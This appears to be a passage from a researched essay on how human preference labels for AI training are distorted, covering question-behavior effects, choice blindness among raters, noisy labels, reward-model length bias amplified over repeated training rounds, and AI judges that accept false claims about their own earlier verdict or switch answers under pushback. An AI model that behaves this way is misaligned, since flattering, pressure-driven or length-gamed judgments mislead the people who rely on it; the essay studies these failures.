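Suppose 900 new raters receive the same instructions. A third go straight to a test set of 40 comparisons. Another third first judge 300 pairs in which the kinder answer is usually also the clearer one, and the rest first judge 300 pairs in which the more useful answer is usually clearer. Everyone takes the test on the same day and again two weeks later, with no labeling in between. To separate the effects of practice from those of tiredness, the developer could have the first group do another dull reading task before the test, for as many hours as the others spend judging pairs.

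| What practice does | First test | Test two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals a preference | Both practiced groups are more consistent than the unpracticed one and prefer the same answers as each other | Much the same |
| Makes a preference | Both practiced groups are more consistent, but they prefer different answers | The difference remains |
| Shifts judgment briefly | The practiced groups prefer different answers | The difference fades |
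| Tires people | The practiced groups and the group that did dull reading use simpler rules than they would when rested | People weigh more factors again |

If views change only because time passes, all three groups should shift by about the same amount between the two tests. Practice could also have several of these effects at once, so the size of each difference matters more than which row fits best.

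The second test is necessary because the evidence conflicts on how long such effects last. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* contrasts one report of constructed preferences lasting for years with another, by Simon et al., of preferences fading within minutes. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson has complained that most studies of these effects never check whether they last.

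Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment with noises came closest to this design, since they assigned the early practice at random and gave everyone the same choices afterward. But every group had the same amount of practice, the 45 test choices also gave participants a lot of practice, and no one was tested again later.

The experiment has to be fairly large. If each rater gave only one test judgment, the developer would need about 1,560 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in favor of the kinder answer. Collecting forty judgments from each rater would greatly reduce that number, but by less than a factor of forty, because one person's answers tend to be similar. A developer that already hires raters in large batches would mainly have to add the random assignment and the second test. It would also have to keep the test items out of the instructions and any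 calibration exercises, because otherwise the groups might agree only because they had all learned the same answers.

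## Does answering leave a lasting change in the person?

Suppose a rater spends two months choosing the gentler of two answers because her instructions favor gentleness. When her contract ends and she goes back to using an assistant for her own questions, she may want what she wanted before, or she may find ordinary answers a little brusque. In the second case, the work has changed her as well as the model. The kidney study followed people for only about two weeks, so it provides little evidence about whether such changes last. Marketing and health researchers have followed people for longer, but usually after asking them only a few questions.

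### Asking people what they will buy

Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, found that asking people about their plans to buy a car or a computer made them more likely to buy one. They called this the mere-measurement effect.

A firm that overlooks the effect of its own survey can overestimate its sales. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 households would buy a car in the next six months, but 36 in every 1,000 would do so after answering a survey about cars. If the firm assumes that other households will buy at the same rate as those it surveyed, it will expect 20% too many sales among them. It can discover the mistake only by tracking similar households that were not surveyed.

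*The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1980 study in which the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would do something socially desirable. Of those people, 31% later reported doing it, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. For undesirable behavior, the figures were 40% with a prediction and 68% without. Researchers now call all such findings the question-behavior effect, whether the question concerns intentions, predictions, past behavior or satisfaction.

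Sherman's figures come from self-reports, and someone who told a researcher that she would help a charity may not want to admit that she didn't. *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question–behavior effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) found larger effects in studies that relied on self-reports, but it also found an effect in studies that observed the behavior directly, so inaccurate self-reports can't explain the whole effect.

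### Smaller effects in more careful trials

Several teams have averaged the results of these experiments, and the table gives each average in standard deviations. An effect of 0.14 is small. If half of people would do something without being asked about it first, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 56%.

| Review | Behavior covered | Tests | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues, 2016 | All kinds | 104 | 0.28 |
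| Another 2016 review, by some of Wilding's colleagues | All kinds | 116 | 0.24 |
| Wilding and colleagues, 2016 | All kinds | 94 | 0.14 |
| Miles and colleagues, 2020 | Health, randomized trials only | 43 | 0.06 |

Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, tried to explain why such reviews disagree by comparing the review of 116 tests with an earlier one of their own, which had found an effect of 0.09 on health behavior. The larger review included studies that hadn't assigned people to groups at random, and it did not rate the studies' risk of bias in a standard way. It also classified behavior differently, but that explained only part of the gap. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their own studies in a similar way, the effect on health behavior rose to 0.14, still below the larger review's 0.29.

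All these averages are probably too high because some results were never published. Researchers often test the effect as a side project in a larger trial, and they may not report it if they find nothing. Wilding and colleagues found that less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign of this problem. They estimated that 20 studies were missing and that including them would reduce the average from 0.14 to 0.08. A similar correction reduced the average in the review of 116 tests from 0.24 to 0.15.

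Researchers who register their plans in advance can't hide a disappointing result so easily. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found six registered trials with 59,053 participants in total. The average effect in these trials was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04, compared with an average of 0.09 in the 37 trials without a registered plan.

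This is a strong reason to doubt the larger estimates, but questions may still change behavior. Two-thirds of the people in the registered trials came from a single British study of bowel-cancer screening, in which some people received a questionnaire with their screening announcement letter and others received only the letter. The six results also varied more than chance would explain. Miles and colleagues still found an effect of 0.07 when they looked only at trials with a low risk of bias, registered or not.

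A mailed questionnaire can also affect only the people who read it. A trial that counts everyone who received one might therefore underestimate the effect on people who, like raters, have to answer every item. However, a questionnaire about screening is partly a reminder to get screened, and raters get no such reminder. Rodrigues and colleagues say that questionnaires still need to be compared with plain reminders. If the two work equally well, we can learn little about preferences from this evidence.

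### How long the effect lasts

Spangenberg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.191 between answering a question and the later behavior when researchers measured the behavior immediately, and 0.119 when they waited more than six months. The differences between delays were not statistically significant, but the review of 116 tests found that the effect shrank significantly as the delay grew.

These comparisons are between different studies, and don't follow the same people over time. Studies that measure behavior immediately presumably take place mostly in laboratories, where effects are larger. Wilding and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.33 in laboratories and 0.07 in the wider community. So part of the apparent decline could come from the difference in setting.

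A survey can change what someone does months later without changing their preferences for that long. Suppose a survey in September asks a man whether he will get a flu shot this winter. He books one that afternoon for December and forgets about it until his phone reminds him. When he gets the shot, the researchers record an effect after three months, although he may care about flu only as much as he did before. The survey only had to influence him for the few minutes it took to book.

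The question may also make an existing attitude easier to recall without changing it. Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996) found that when people who already owned a car answered questions about their buying intentions, their later purchases matched their attitudes to the brands more closely. First-time buyers who answered the questions became more likely to choose brands with a large market share. The owners seem to have acted on opinions they already had, which is consistent with Plott's hypothesis. The first-time buyers had less experience and may have chosen the brands they knew best. If raters are similar, rating would lead those with firm tastes to act on them more consistently, while those without firm tastes might start to favor whatever style of answer their work had made familiar.

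Raters also get paid, and it isn't clear whether that matters. Wilding and colleagues describe an experiment in which people received a questionnaire about bowel screening, with or without a £5 reward for returning it, while a control group received an unrelated questionnaire. Of the people asked about screening, 97.8% returned their screening kits when offered no reward and 94.3% when offered the reward, compared with 94.5% of the control group. One explanation is that people feel uncomfortable if they express support for screening and then don't do it, but less so if they can tell themselves they answered for the money. Yet when Wilding and colleagues reanalyzed the review of 116 tests, studies that offered an incentive tended to show larger effects.

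The biggest obstacle to applying this work to AI raters is that in nearly all of it, researchers asked people about their own conduct. Someone who says she will vote has a statement to live up to on election day, but a rater who prefers one letter of advice to another hasn't committed herself to doing anything and may never face the choice in her own life. Her job is closer to studies in which people choose between two things and then explain their choice.

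### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between two faces. On some trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, then asked people to explain their choice. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained, often confidently and in detail, why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

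People are better at noticing that their answers have been changed when they care about the opinion. In 2012, Lars Hall, Johansson and a colleague reversed people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and the participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. Many still argued for the opposite of the view they had recorded.

Two later studies found that the effect can continue after people have explained their supposed choice. In a 2014 study, people who had accepted a swapped face carried the false preference into later choices. In a 2013 study, researchers secretly reversed some of people's stated political attitudes and found that their voting intentions shifted. Wu cites both as evidence that choice blindness changes preferences, but doesn't give the size of either shift or say how long it lasted. Readers therefore can't tell from Wu's account whether voters changed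 their minds only for the rest of the interview or until election day.

These results avoid the flaw that Chen and Risen found in older experiments, where a choice could reveal a hidden taste without changing it. After a swap, the person's original choice is evidence that she prefers the face she first picked. If she next chooses the face she was tricked into defending, a hidden taste is unlikely to explain it.

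Researchers can still exaggerate the change if they look only at swaps that people missed. Suppose half of people's choices reflect strong preferences and half reflect weak ones, and that without any swaps they would repeat 95% of the strong choices and 55% of the weak ones, or 75% overall. Now suppose they notice every swap when the preference is strong and miss every swap when it is weak. Even if the swaps had no effect, people would repeat only 55% of the choices whose swaps they missed, because those choices all reflected weak preferences. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing all the swapped choices, noticed or not, with all the unswapped ones.

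### Two hundred swapped labels

Wu applied the method to preference labels. The study recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of short AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Participants read the conversation, saw both answers side by side, and picked the better one. For half of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a new page, which showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Four of those pages showed the answer they had rejected.

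Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% undetected. Language models then sorted the written explanations by which answer each one drew on, and a person checked the results.

| What the explanation did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
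| Gave only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim about the planet's brightness.

Only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly used the content of the swapped choice, so the 91% figure does not show that almost everyone adopted it. Far more explanations gave reasons for the answer the person had actually picked. Wu suggests that these participants detected the swap implicitly or remembered their original choice. They may also have barely looked at the new page and written down the reason they already had in mind. In either case, their explanations show no sign that the swap changed their view.

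Participants who noticed a swap also had reasons to say nothing. Someone might take the wrong answer for a glitch and write a line of praise just to continue. In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had never objected described the swap. Counting the 11 who had objected at least once, 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness. The 11 objectors caught 41% of their own swaps, so the overall detection rate of 9% doesn't describe a typical participant well. The published range of 86% to 94% undetected also looks too narrow, because it treats the 200 swaps as independent when the detections were concentrated in these 11 people.

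The pairs may have been unusually easy to confuse. Wu excluded pairs only if the two texts were nearly identical, so some could still have been very similar. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If they barely preferred one answer to the other, it isn't surprising that they accepted either.

More importantly, the swap came after the choice, and a labeling platform would already have stored the choice by then. A rater who misses the swap may still have had good reasons for her first choice. The experiment shows that many raters wouldn't notice if a platform showed them the wrong answer as their own, at least when the rejected answer is no longer on the screen. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both answers visible. To find out whether the first choice was sound, the study would have needed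 raters to make it again.

The study also didn't ask participants again later, so it couldn't show whether anyone's preference had moved. A follow-up could show participants the same pairs a week later and compare how often they repeat their choices on swapped and unswapped pairs. If people normally repeat 75% of their choices, detecting a drop to 65% would take about 330 pairs of each kind, and more if each person judged several. Wu's single-author preprint would therefore have been too small to settle the matter even with a follow-up. Wu leaves the stability of raters' preferences and their long-term drift to future research. Lasting change in people who label AI outputs remains largely untested.

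### What writing a reason may do

Many developers would like raters to explain their choices because a click alone gives little information. An explanation can expose a mistake that a click would not. The participant who accepted in their explanation that Lucifer is a planet showed that they couldn't be relied on to check facts about astronomy.

A person's stated reason is less reliable as an account of what caused the choice. In a 1977 paper that Wu cites, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist. Similarly, a rater who picks answer A because it is on the left may sincerely report that it is kinder. A developer who trains on both her choices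 and her reasons would then record the same bias twice, the second time mislabeled as a preference for kindness.

Giving a reason might also affect the rater's later choices. Suppose the rater in the sister example had no particular principle in mind when she clicked on A, and then wrote that kindness matters most when families quarrel. The next prompt is about a feud over an inheritance. If she picks the kinder answer again to be consistent with what she wrote, her explanation of the first label has influenced the second. But she may also have realized while writing that kindness really is what she cares about in such cases, and her labels would look the same either way.

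Having to justify a choice can influence her even before she chooses. Wu's participants had to justify half of their choices and presumably couldn't tell in advance which half, which would give them a reason to choose the answer that was easier to defend. It is much easier to write that an answer has a clear list of steps than to explain why a sentence sounds cold. Slovic suspected that ease of justification affects choices in general.

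A developer can test for both effects by asking a random subset of raters for reasons. If those raters choose more lists from the first day, they are probably choosing what they can defend. If they start out like everyone else and gradually come to favor the qualities they write about, their explanations are probably changing their standards. If they still favor those qualities a month after they stop writing explanations, the change has lasted. The other raters should spend the same time on another writing task, such as summarizing the user's request, because anyone who has to write about an answer will read it more slowly.

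### Choosing first and explaining afterward

Some interfaces try to keep people's explanations from changing their choices by locking each choice before asking about it. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, built one to compare seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. More than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons. In each comparison, they heard two recordings of the same sentence and chose the first, the second, "both good" or "both bad". The interface locked that choice before showing six more detailed questions about qualities such as clear pronunciation, expressiveness and background noise.

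The researchers wanted to avoid overloading people and to stop them from rationalizing. The lock keeps each person's first reaction in the data. Without it, someone who prefers the first voice but rates the second higher on four of the six qualities might go back and change her overall choice to match.

The lock can't stop listeners from thinking about the six qualities, though. They had already practiced justifying their choices by those qualities during recruitment. Each then judged 150 sentences, so after the first one they knew what would follow. By the tenth, a listener may well be mentally scoring the recordings on pronunciation and expressiveness before making the overall choice.

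The detailed ratings have the opposite problem, because nothing prevents the choice from influencing them. A listener who has just chosen the first voice may rate it as livelier and clearer so that her answers agree, although Anand and colleagues describe the ratings as an independent breakdown. A program given only the detailed ratings predicted the overall choice correctly 86.1% of the time, including in languages it hadn't trained on. The researchers take this as a sign that people use stable criteria, but the same result would occur if people adjusted their ratings to fit a choice they could no longer change.

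The researchers could separate these explanations by having a second group answer the six questions without making an overall choice. If the second group's ratings predicted the first group's choices nearly as well, the criteria would be real and widely shared. If they predicted those choices much less accurately, the original listeners might have been adjusting their ratings to fit their choices, although people may also hear voices differently. The researchers could check for that by asking the original listeners to rate the recordings again after they had forgotten their choices.

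A permanent lock also preserves mistakes. A listener may not notice that a recording skipped a word until she reads a question about skipped words, and by then she can't change her choice. The interface could let her submit a second overall choice and keep a record of both. The developer would probably want the second if she changed her choice because of the missing word, but if she changed it only to match her ratings, the first might better predict what she will enjoy hearing.

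Wu recommends nearly the reverse order, in which raters state their criteria before they commit to a choice. That makes sense for a medical answer, where a checklist can catch a dangerous error that a first impression may miss. For a voice, the first impression is much of what the listener will experience in use, and a checklist may lead her to reward qualities she would never have noticed. Anand and colleagues didn't compare their interface with one that had no lock or that put the detailed questions first, so the benefit of locking remains an assumption. A developer could test it by assigning the two orders at random, letting people use each winning voice for a week, and checking which order led to the voice they wanted to keep.

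## Do the distortions cancel out when a model is trained on the labels?

The developer trains on each rater's labels along with many thousands of others. Some of the errors in a dataset that large will cancel out, and which ones do depends on how they arose.

### Three errors in the same comparison

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the letter (answer A) to the visit (answer B), but a fifth of them click the wrong button, whichever answer they prefer. A then gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62% of the votes. The gap between the fitted scores falls from 0.85 to 0.49, so training pushes the assistant toward A less than it should, but still in the right direction. A developer who knows the error rate can even recover the original figure:

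$$\frac{0.62-0.2}{1-2\times 0.2} = 0.70$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar correction for a method that trains the assistant on pairs of answers without a reward model. The correction fails when half the labels are wrong, because its denominator is then zero and the labels contain no information.

Now suppose A is worse than B. Its true score is 0.2 lower, so 45% of raters would choose it on its merits, but A is longer, and length adds 0.5 to its apparent score. A then appears to score 0.3 above B, and 57% of raters choose it. With 100 labels, the developer could plausibly see anything from 48% to 67% and might suspect a tie. With 10,000, the range narrows to about a point on either side of 57%, and the developer becomes wrongly sure that A is better.

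If the pull came from A's position on the screen instead, random order would bring the result back to 45%, the average of 57% on the favored side and 33% on the other. Other pulls are harder to randomize away. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state while working affects her judgments mainly on certain kinds of prompt, and that raters who work under the same conditions can share these effects. A reward model would then probably learn these effects as if they were preferences. Developers can also create a pull themselves, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did on purpose.

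Suppose that 40% of raters have no opinion, and that only 40% of the rest prefer A, the longer answer. If the raters with no opinion guessed evenly, A would get 44% and lose. But if they pick the longer answer 70% of the time, A gets 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 52%, and wins. The raters with no opinion have changed which answer wins, and hiring more raters from the same population wouldn't fix this.

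A developer can't tell from the vote share alone which of these errors occurred, and a wrong guess can make the error worse. If the developer assumes that 20% of labels are random slips and corrects for them, the 57% in the second example becomes 62% and the 52% in the third becomes 53%, which increases the lead of an answer that should have lost.

### Stricter verdicts from steadier raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of a systematic bias when they compared the spread of each rater's PluriHarms scores within themes with the spread in random groups of prompts. The half of raters whose scores were more scattered within themes gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points lower than the other half's on a 100-point scale. The correlation between scatter and average harm score was −0.65. If scatter were only random noise, the two halves should have had about the same average.

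The researchers then imitated a developer with a small budget by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and checking whether most of them scored it above 50. They report that excluding the more scattered raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the steadier half of the raters voted, and for 11 prompts when only the more scattered half did. The two counts together make 18.7%, so it isn't clear what the 18.6% measures. Some verdicts would also flip if the developer kept a random half of the raters, since most of the prompts are borderline by design, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

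Their abstract also reports that filtering shifts the average score by over 13 points, but that is the difference between the two halves' averages. The average for everyone lies midway between them, so dropping one half would shift it by about 6.6 points.

A rater whose scores vary widely within a theme may not be inconsistent, because nobody scored the same prompt twice and prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. For example, a strict rater might score five prompts about self-harm 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, while a lenient rater scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They rank the prompts identically, but the lenient rater's scores have 16 times the variance, because the strict rater's scores start at 80 and can't go above 100.

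The comparison with random groups of the same rater's scores removes the effect of a general habit of using a narrow part of the scale. It doesn't help if a strict rater's scores bunch near the top only in the themes that seem most harmful. Li and colleagues chose 64% of the prompts from the middle of their range of harm, which leaves most raters some room to vary their scores, but a strict rater may place even those prompts near 100. Limited room could therefore produce part of the link between scatter and leniency. If it explains the link, the most lenient raters should also show little scatter, because scores close to 0 have little room to vary either.

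Even if the lean is real, the steadier raters aren't necessarily better judges of harm, because someone can consistently apply a standard that is too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve one.

### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu trained reward models on labels with errors added on purpose. The 160,800 pairs came from the same Anthropic dataset as the answers in Wu's experiment on swapped choices. Wu reversed the labels of 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs at random and trained two models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then used unaltered test pairs to measure each model's accuracy (how often it gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen) and the average margin between the two scores.

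The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Accuracy changed little, with the smaller model losing 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and 4.5 points when 30% were. Wu concludes that developers who monitor accuracy would miss the damage.

Random labeling errors shrink the gap between two answers' scores long before they change the order. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing 24% of labels at random halves the gap for a 70% preference, and reversing 19% halves it for a 90% preference. A reward model that fitted its labels perfectly would therefore lose about half the gap at these error rates but still rank the answers correctly.

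A model's answers can still change when its accuracy barely does. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model picked a different answer on 11% of test pairs, but the pairs it newly got right nearly offset those it newly got wrong. Retraining from a different random start would also change some answers, so the reversed labels may not have caused all of these changes.

Random errors also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random reversals can't make the labels favor longer answers, so the correlation probably rose because length is easier to learn than quality and stands out more as the labels become less informative. If so, random errors in the labels can produce a systematic bias in the model.

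### Close calls and added errors

Which pairs were mislabeled mattered more than how many. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clear cases left most of the signal intact, while reversing the close calls nearly destroyed it in both models. Raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so this could be a serious problem.

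But Wu reversed every close call in that 30%. Raters who can't decide would get about half of them right by guessing, and would get most of them wrong only if they shared a bias. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates errors more realistically for a related task, in which a label records which of two preferences is stronger. The chance of an error rises as the two preferences become more similar, but never exceeds 50%.

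Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used a model trained on the original labels to judge the choices. The choices got worse as errors increased. With half the labels reversed, they were no better than random picks, which was inevitable because such labels contain no information. Wu warns that even the model trained on those labels gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more to choose from. Any scoring rule would do that, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two, but the warning is still useful to developers who treat rising reward scores as proof of progress.

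Wu's percentages count only the errors added to the original labels, which already contained some. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in this dataset are noisy. If those were all random errors, no model could agree with more than 61% of similar labels, but Wu's smaller model appears to have agreed with about 67%. Many of the supposedly noisy labels therefore probably follow a pattern, which could be a minority taste or a bias that many raters share.

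*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, on a different dataset, using graded preferences instead of simple choices. Corrupting a quarter of the labels at random reduced its average accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 80.4%. A systematic shift in the grades left accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. These results suggest that training can withstand a lot of error, but they are for accuracy, the measure that hardly changed in Wu's experiment. A shift in grades may also do less damage than a bias toward one kind of answer.

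### Five layouts for the same tweets

Wu's errors were artificial, but an older experiment used differences caused by the screen layout. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, each using one of five layouts. One layout showed both questions on a single screen, and two showed them on separate screens in opposite orders. In the other two, people answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other. Across the layouts, the share of labels marking a tweet as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share marking it as offensive from 51.6% to 59.0%.

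The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between layouts on hate speech ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for the majority labels and from 0.75 to 0.84 for the trained models' predictions. Training seems to have canceled much of the disagreement, which isn't surprising given that only three people labeled each tweet in each layout.

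Training didn't cancel all of the distortion. The models still differed in their predictions and performance, and the single-screen layout produced the least accurate model for offensive language. The experiment didn't repeat any layout with a second group of people, so some of the remaining difference may be due to chance. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they probably hadn't learned many quirks specific to one layout. No layout was clearly best, and Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels with several.

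### Two groups of raters and one ranking

Differences between raters may matter less when a developer only wants to rank models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers' and experts' judgments of the same pairs of answers from six models, with two people from each group judging every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time (including cases where only one group called a tie) and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But the two groups ranked the six models in the same order. A smaller dataset with six other models gave the same result.

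The individual differences mostly canceled out because a model's win rate averages over many pairs. Switching from one group to the other typically moved a win rate by about 2 percentage points, less than the gap between most neighboring models in the ranking. The gaps would be smaller if more models were spread over the same range. Jha estimates that at least one model would change places 86% of the time with ten models, and that a change would be nearly certain with twenty.

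The estimate for ten models may be too high, and nobody ranked ten models in this study. Jha gives one close pair among the six models a 38% chance of swapping places, but only 28% of the rankings changed at all when Jha resampled the data. These figures are inconsistent, because any swap changes the ranking. The formula used for ten models matches the 28% only if the six models are evenly spaced, which they weren't. With their actual gaps, the formula predicts that about 60% of rankings would change.

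Matching rankings can also both be wrong. If crowdworkers and experts favor long answers equally, both groups will overrate a wordy model. Differences that cancel in a ranking also may not cancel in a reward model, which learns from the text of each pair. Suppose experts prefer more cautious medical advice and bolder recipes than crowdworkers do. A model's overall win rate could be the same with either group's labels, but reward models trained on those labels could learn different rules for medicine and cooking. Jha expects reward models to be affected but didn't test any.

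### Labels that train and grade the next model

Developers often repeat the whole process. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that they can collect human feedback on the updated model's answers, refine the reward model with it, and train the assistant again. This helps because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a trained assistant may write answers unlike any in the first reward model's training data. But repeating the process can also make a small distortion grow.

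Suppose half of an assistant's answers about family quarrels are long and half are short. On their merits, raters would score the long ones 0.2 lower, but length again adds 0.5, so the reward model scores them 0.3 higher. Under the standard training objective, with the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.5, the ideal result of one round is to multiply the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.3/0.5}$, or about 1.8. If each round starts from the model that the previous round produced, the share of long answers changes like this:

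| Rounds of training | Long answers, with the pull toward length | Long answers, if raters judged only on merit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 40% |
| 2 | 77% | 31% |
| 3 | 86% | 23% |

The raters are no more biased in the third round than in the first. The same pull has acted on the assistant three times.

If the developer then asks similar raters to compare the new assistant with the old one, the raters will tend to prefer the new one's longer answers, so the test repeats the error it was supposed to catch. Showing raters a model's suggestions adds another problem, since GPT-4 scored much higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

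Raters' standards may also change between rounds as they get used to the assistant's style, which could strengthen or weaken the pull. Simulations usually leave this out. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds, but it uses a large, fixed reward model instead of people to supply the labels, so the labeling standard is the same in every round.

A developer can look for such drift by hiding some of the first assistant's answers in every later batch. New raters should judge the same batch, because a change in public taste would affect them as well.

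### AI judges as a substitute

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by using a language model as the judge, since it doesn't get tired or bored. Wu tested fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on a version of the swapped-choice experiment. Each model compared two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

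Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models could reread their earlier reasons, so Wu repeated the test with only their choices on record. Acceptance rose significantly in only four models, and six models caught nearly every false statement with or without their reasons. The largest increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu's abstract mentions this surge to over 50% without saying that it occurred in only one model.

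The models switched answers more easily when Wu openly disagreed with them. In this test, Wu reported each model's choice correctly but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median switching rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models that Wu tested properly on this.

A labeling system would normally store the judge's first choice without challenging it, so neither result shows that the first choice was bad. Changing the choice under pressure could matter if the judge reads a conversation in which the user has already praised one of the answers.

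Sensitivity to the setup affects the first choice directly. Jha had three AI judges compare each pair of answers in both orders. Swapping the order reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. When one judge had to give its verdicts in a different technical format, they matched its earlier ones only 47% of the time.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the 2023 experiment. It varied whether the models judged hate speech and offensive language together, whether they saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether they also had to state their confidence. When a model repeated the task with the same setup, its labels had a median agreement of 0.91, on a scale like the one used for the layouts. When the setup changed, it fell to 0.76.

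Across all the models and setups, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Most of the widest differences came from the choice of model, but the setup mattered too. When Reiter and colleagues left out the setups that asked for confidence, which the human experiment didn't do, the results still varied 1.4 times as much as the human results for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. This comparison is rough because the human and AI setups weren't identical. The researchers also didn't train any models on the labels, so they can't say how much of the variation would have canceled out.

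Asking labelers how confident they were raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points, so a developer who adds this question to find unreliable labels also changes the labels. Putting both questions together made people label fewer tweets as offensive but made the models label more, so a developer can't assume that a setup will affect an AI judge the way it affects people.

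AI judges have one clear advantage because a developer can run the same judge under dozens of setups without its earlier answers affecting later ones. But developers usually check a judge by how often it agrees with people, so if people favor long answers, a judge that didn't would score worse. Jha's three judges also agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points, so their apparent quality depended partly on whose labels were the standard.

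### Matching the remedy to the error

Most remedies work against some errors and leave others untouched:

| Remedy | What it can reveal or reduce | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items | Random slips and unstable answers | A lean that is the same every time |
| Vary the wording or layout | Answers that depend on one version | Anything that all the versions have in common |
| Randomize the order | A preference for one side of the screen | A preference for length or confidence |
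| Allow ties and "no opinion" | Choices that raters had to invent | Raters who choose anyway, or use the option to save effort |
| Weight labels by reliability | Raters or items with many random errors | Biases that reliable raters have too |

Weighting can correct the result in the example where 40% of raters have no opinion. If their labels count half as much as everyone else's, A's share falls from 52% to 47.5% and B wins, which is the correct result. The developer can find these raters by repeating items, because a rater who independently picks the longer answer 70% of the time on each showing repeats her choice only 58% of the time. But if she picks the longer answer every time, her labels will look consistent, and the developer may give them extra weight.

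Newer training methods estimate errors for each item. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes one that trains a small network to estimate, from the prompt and the two answers, how likely a label is to have been reversed. This suits close calls better than a single error rate for the whole dataset. But the method assumes that every label started as a preference that follows the Bradley–Terry model and may then have been flipped. It has no separate category for people who never had a preference.

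A developer can vary the wording without collecting extra labels by showing different versions to different raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest doing this for 10% to 15% of items and estimate that a skilled writer could prepare 1,000 pairs of wordings in two to four hours. That allows 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which seems far too little for wordings that must mean the same thing. In one of their examples of a valid pair, raters judge how harmful a prompt is under one wording and how dangerous it is under the other. An insult can be harmful without being dangerous, so a rater could reasonably score it differently under the two wordings.

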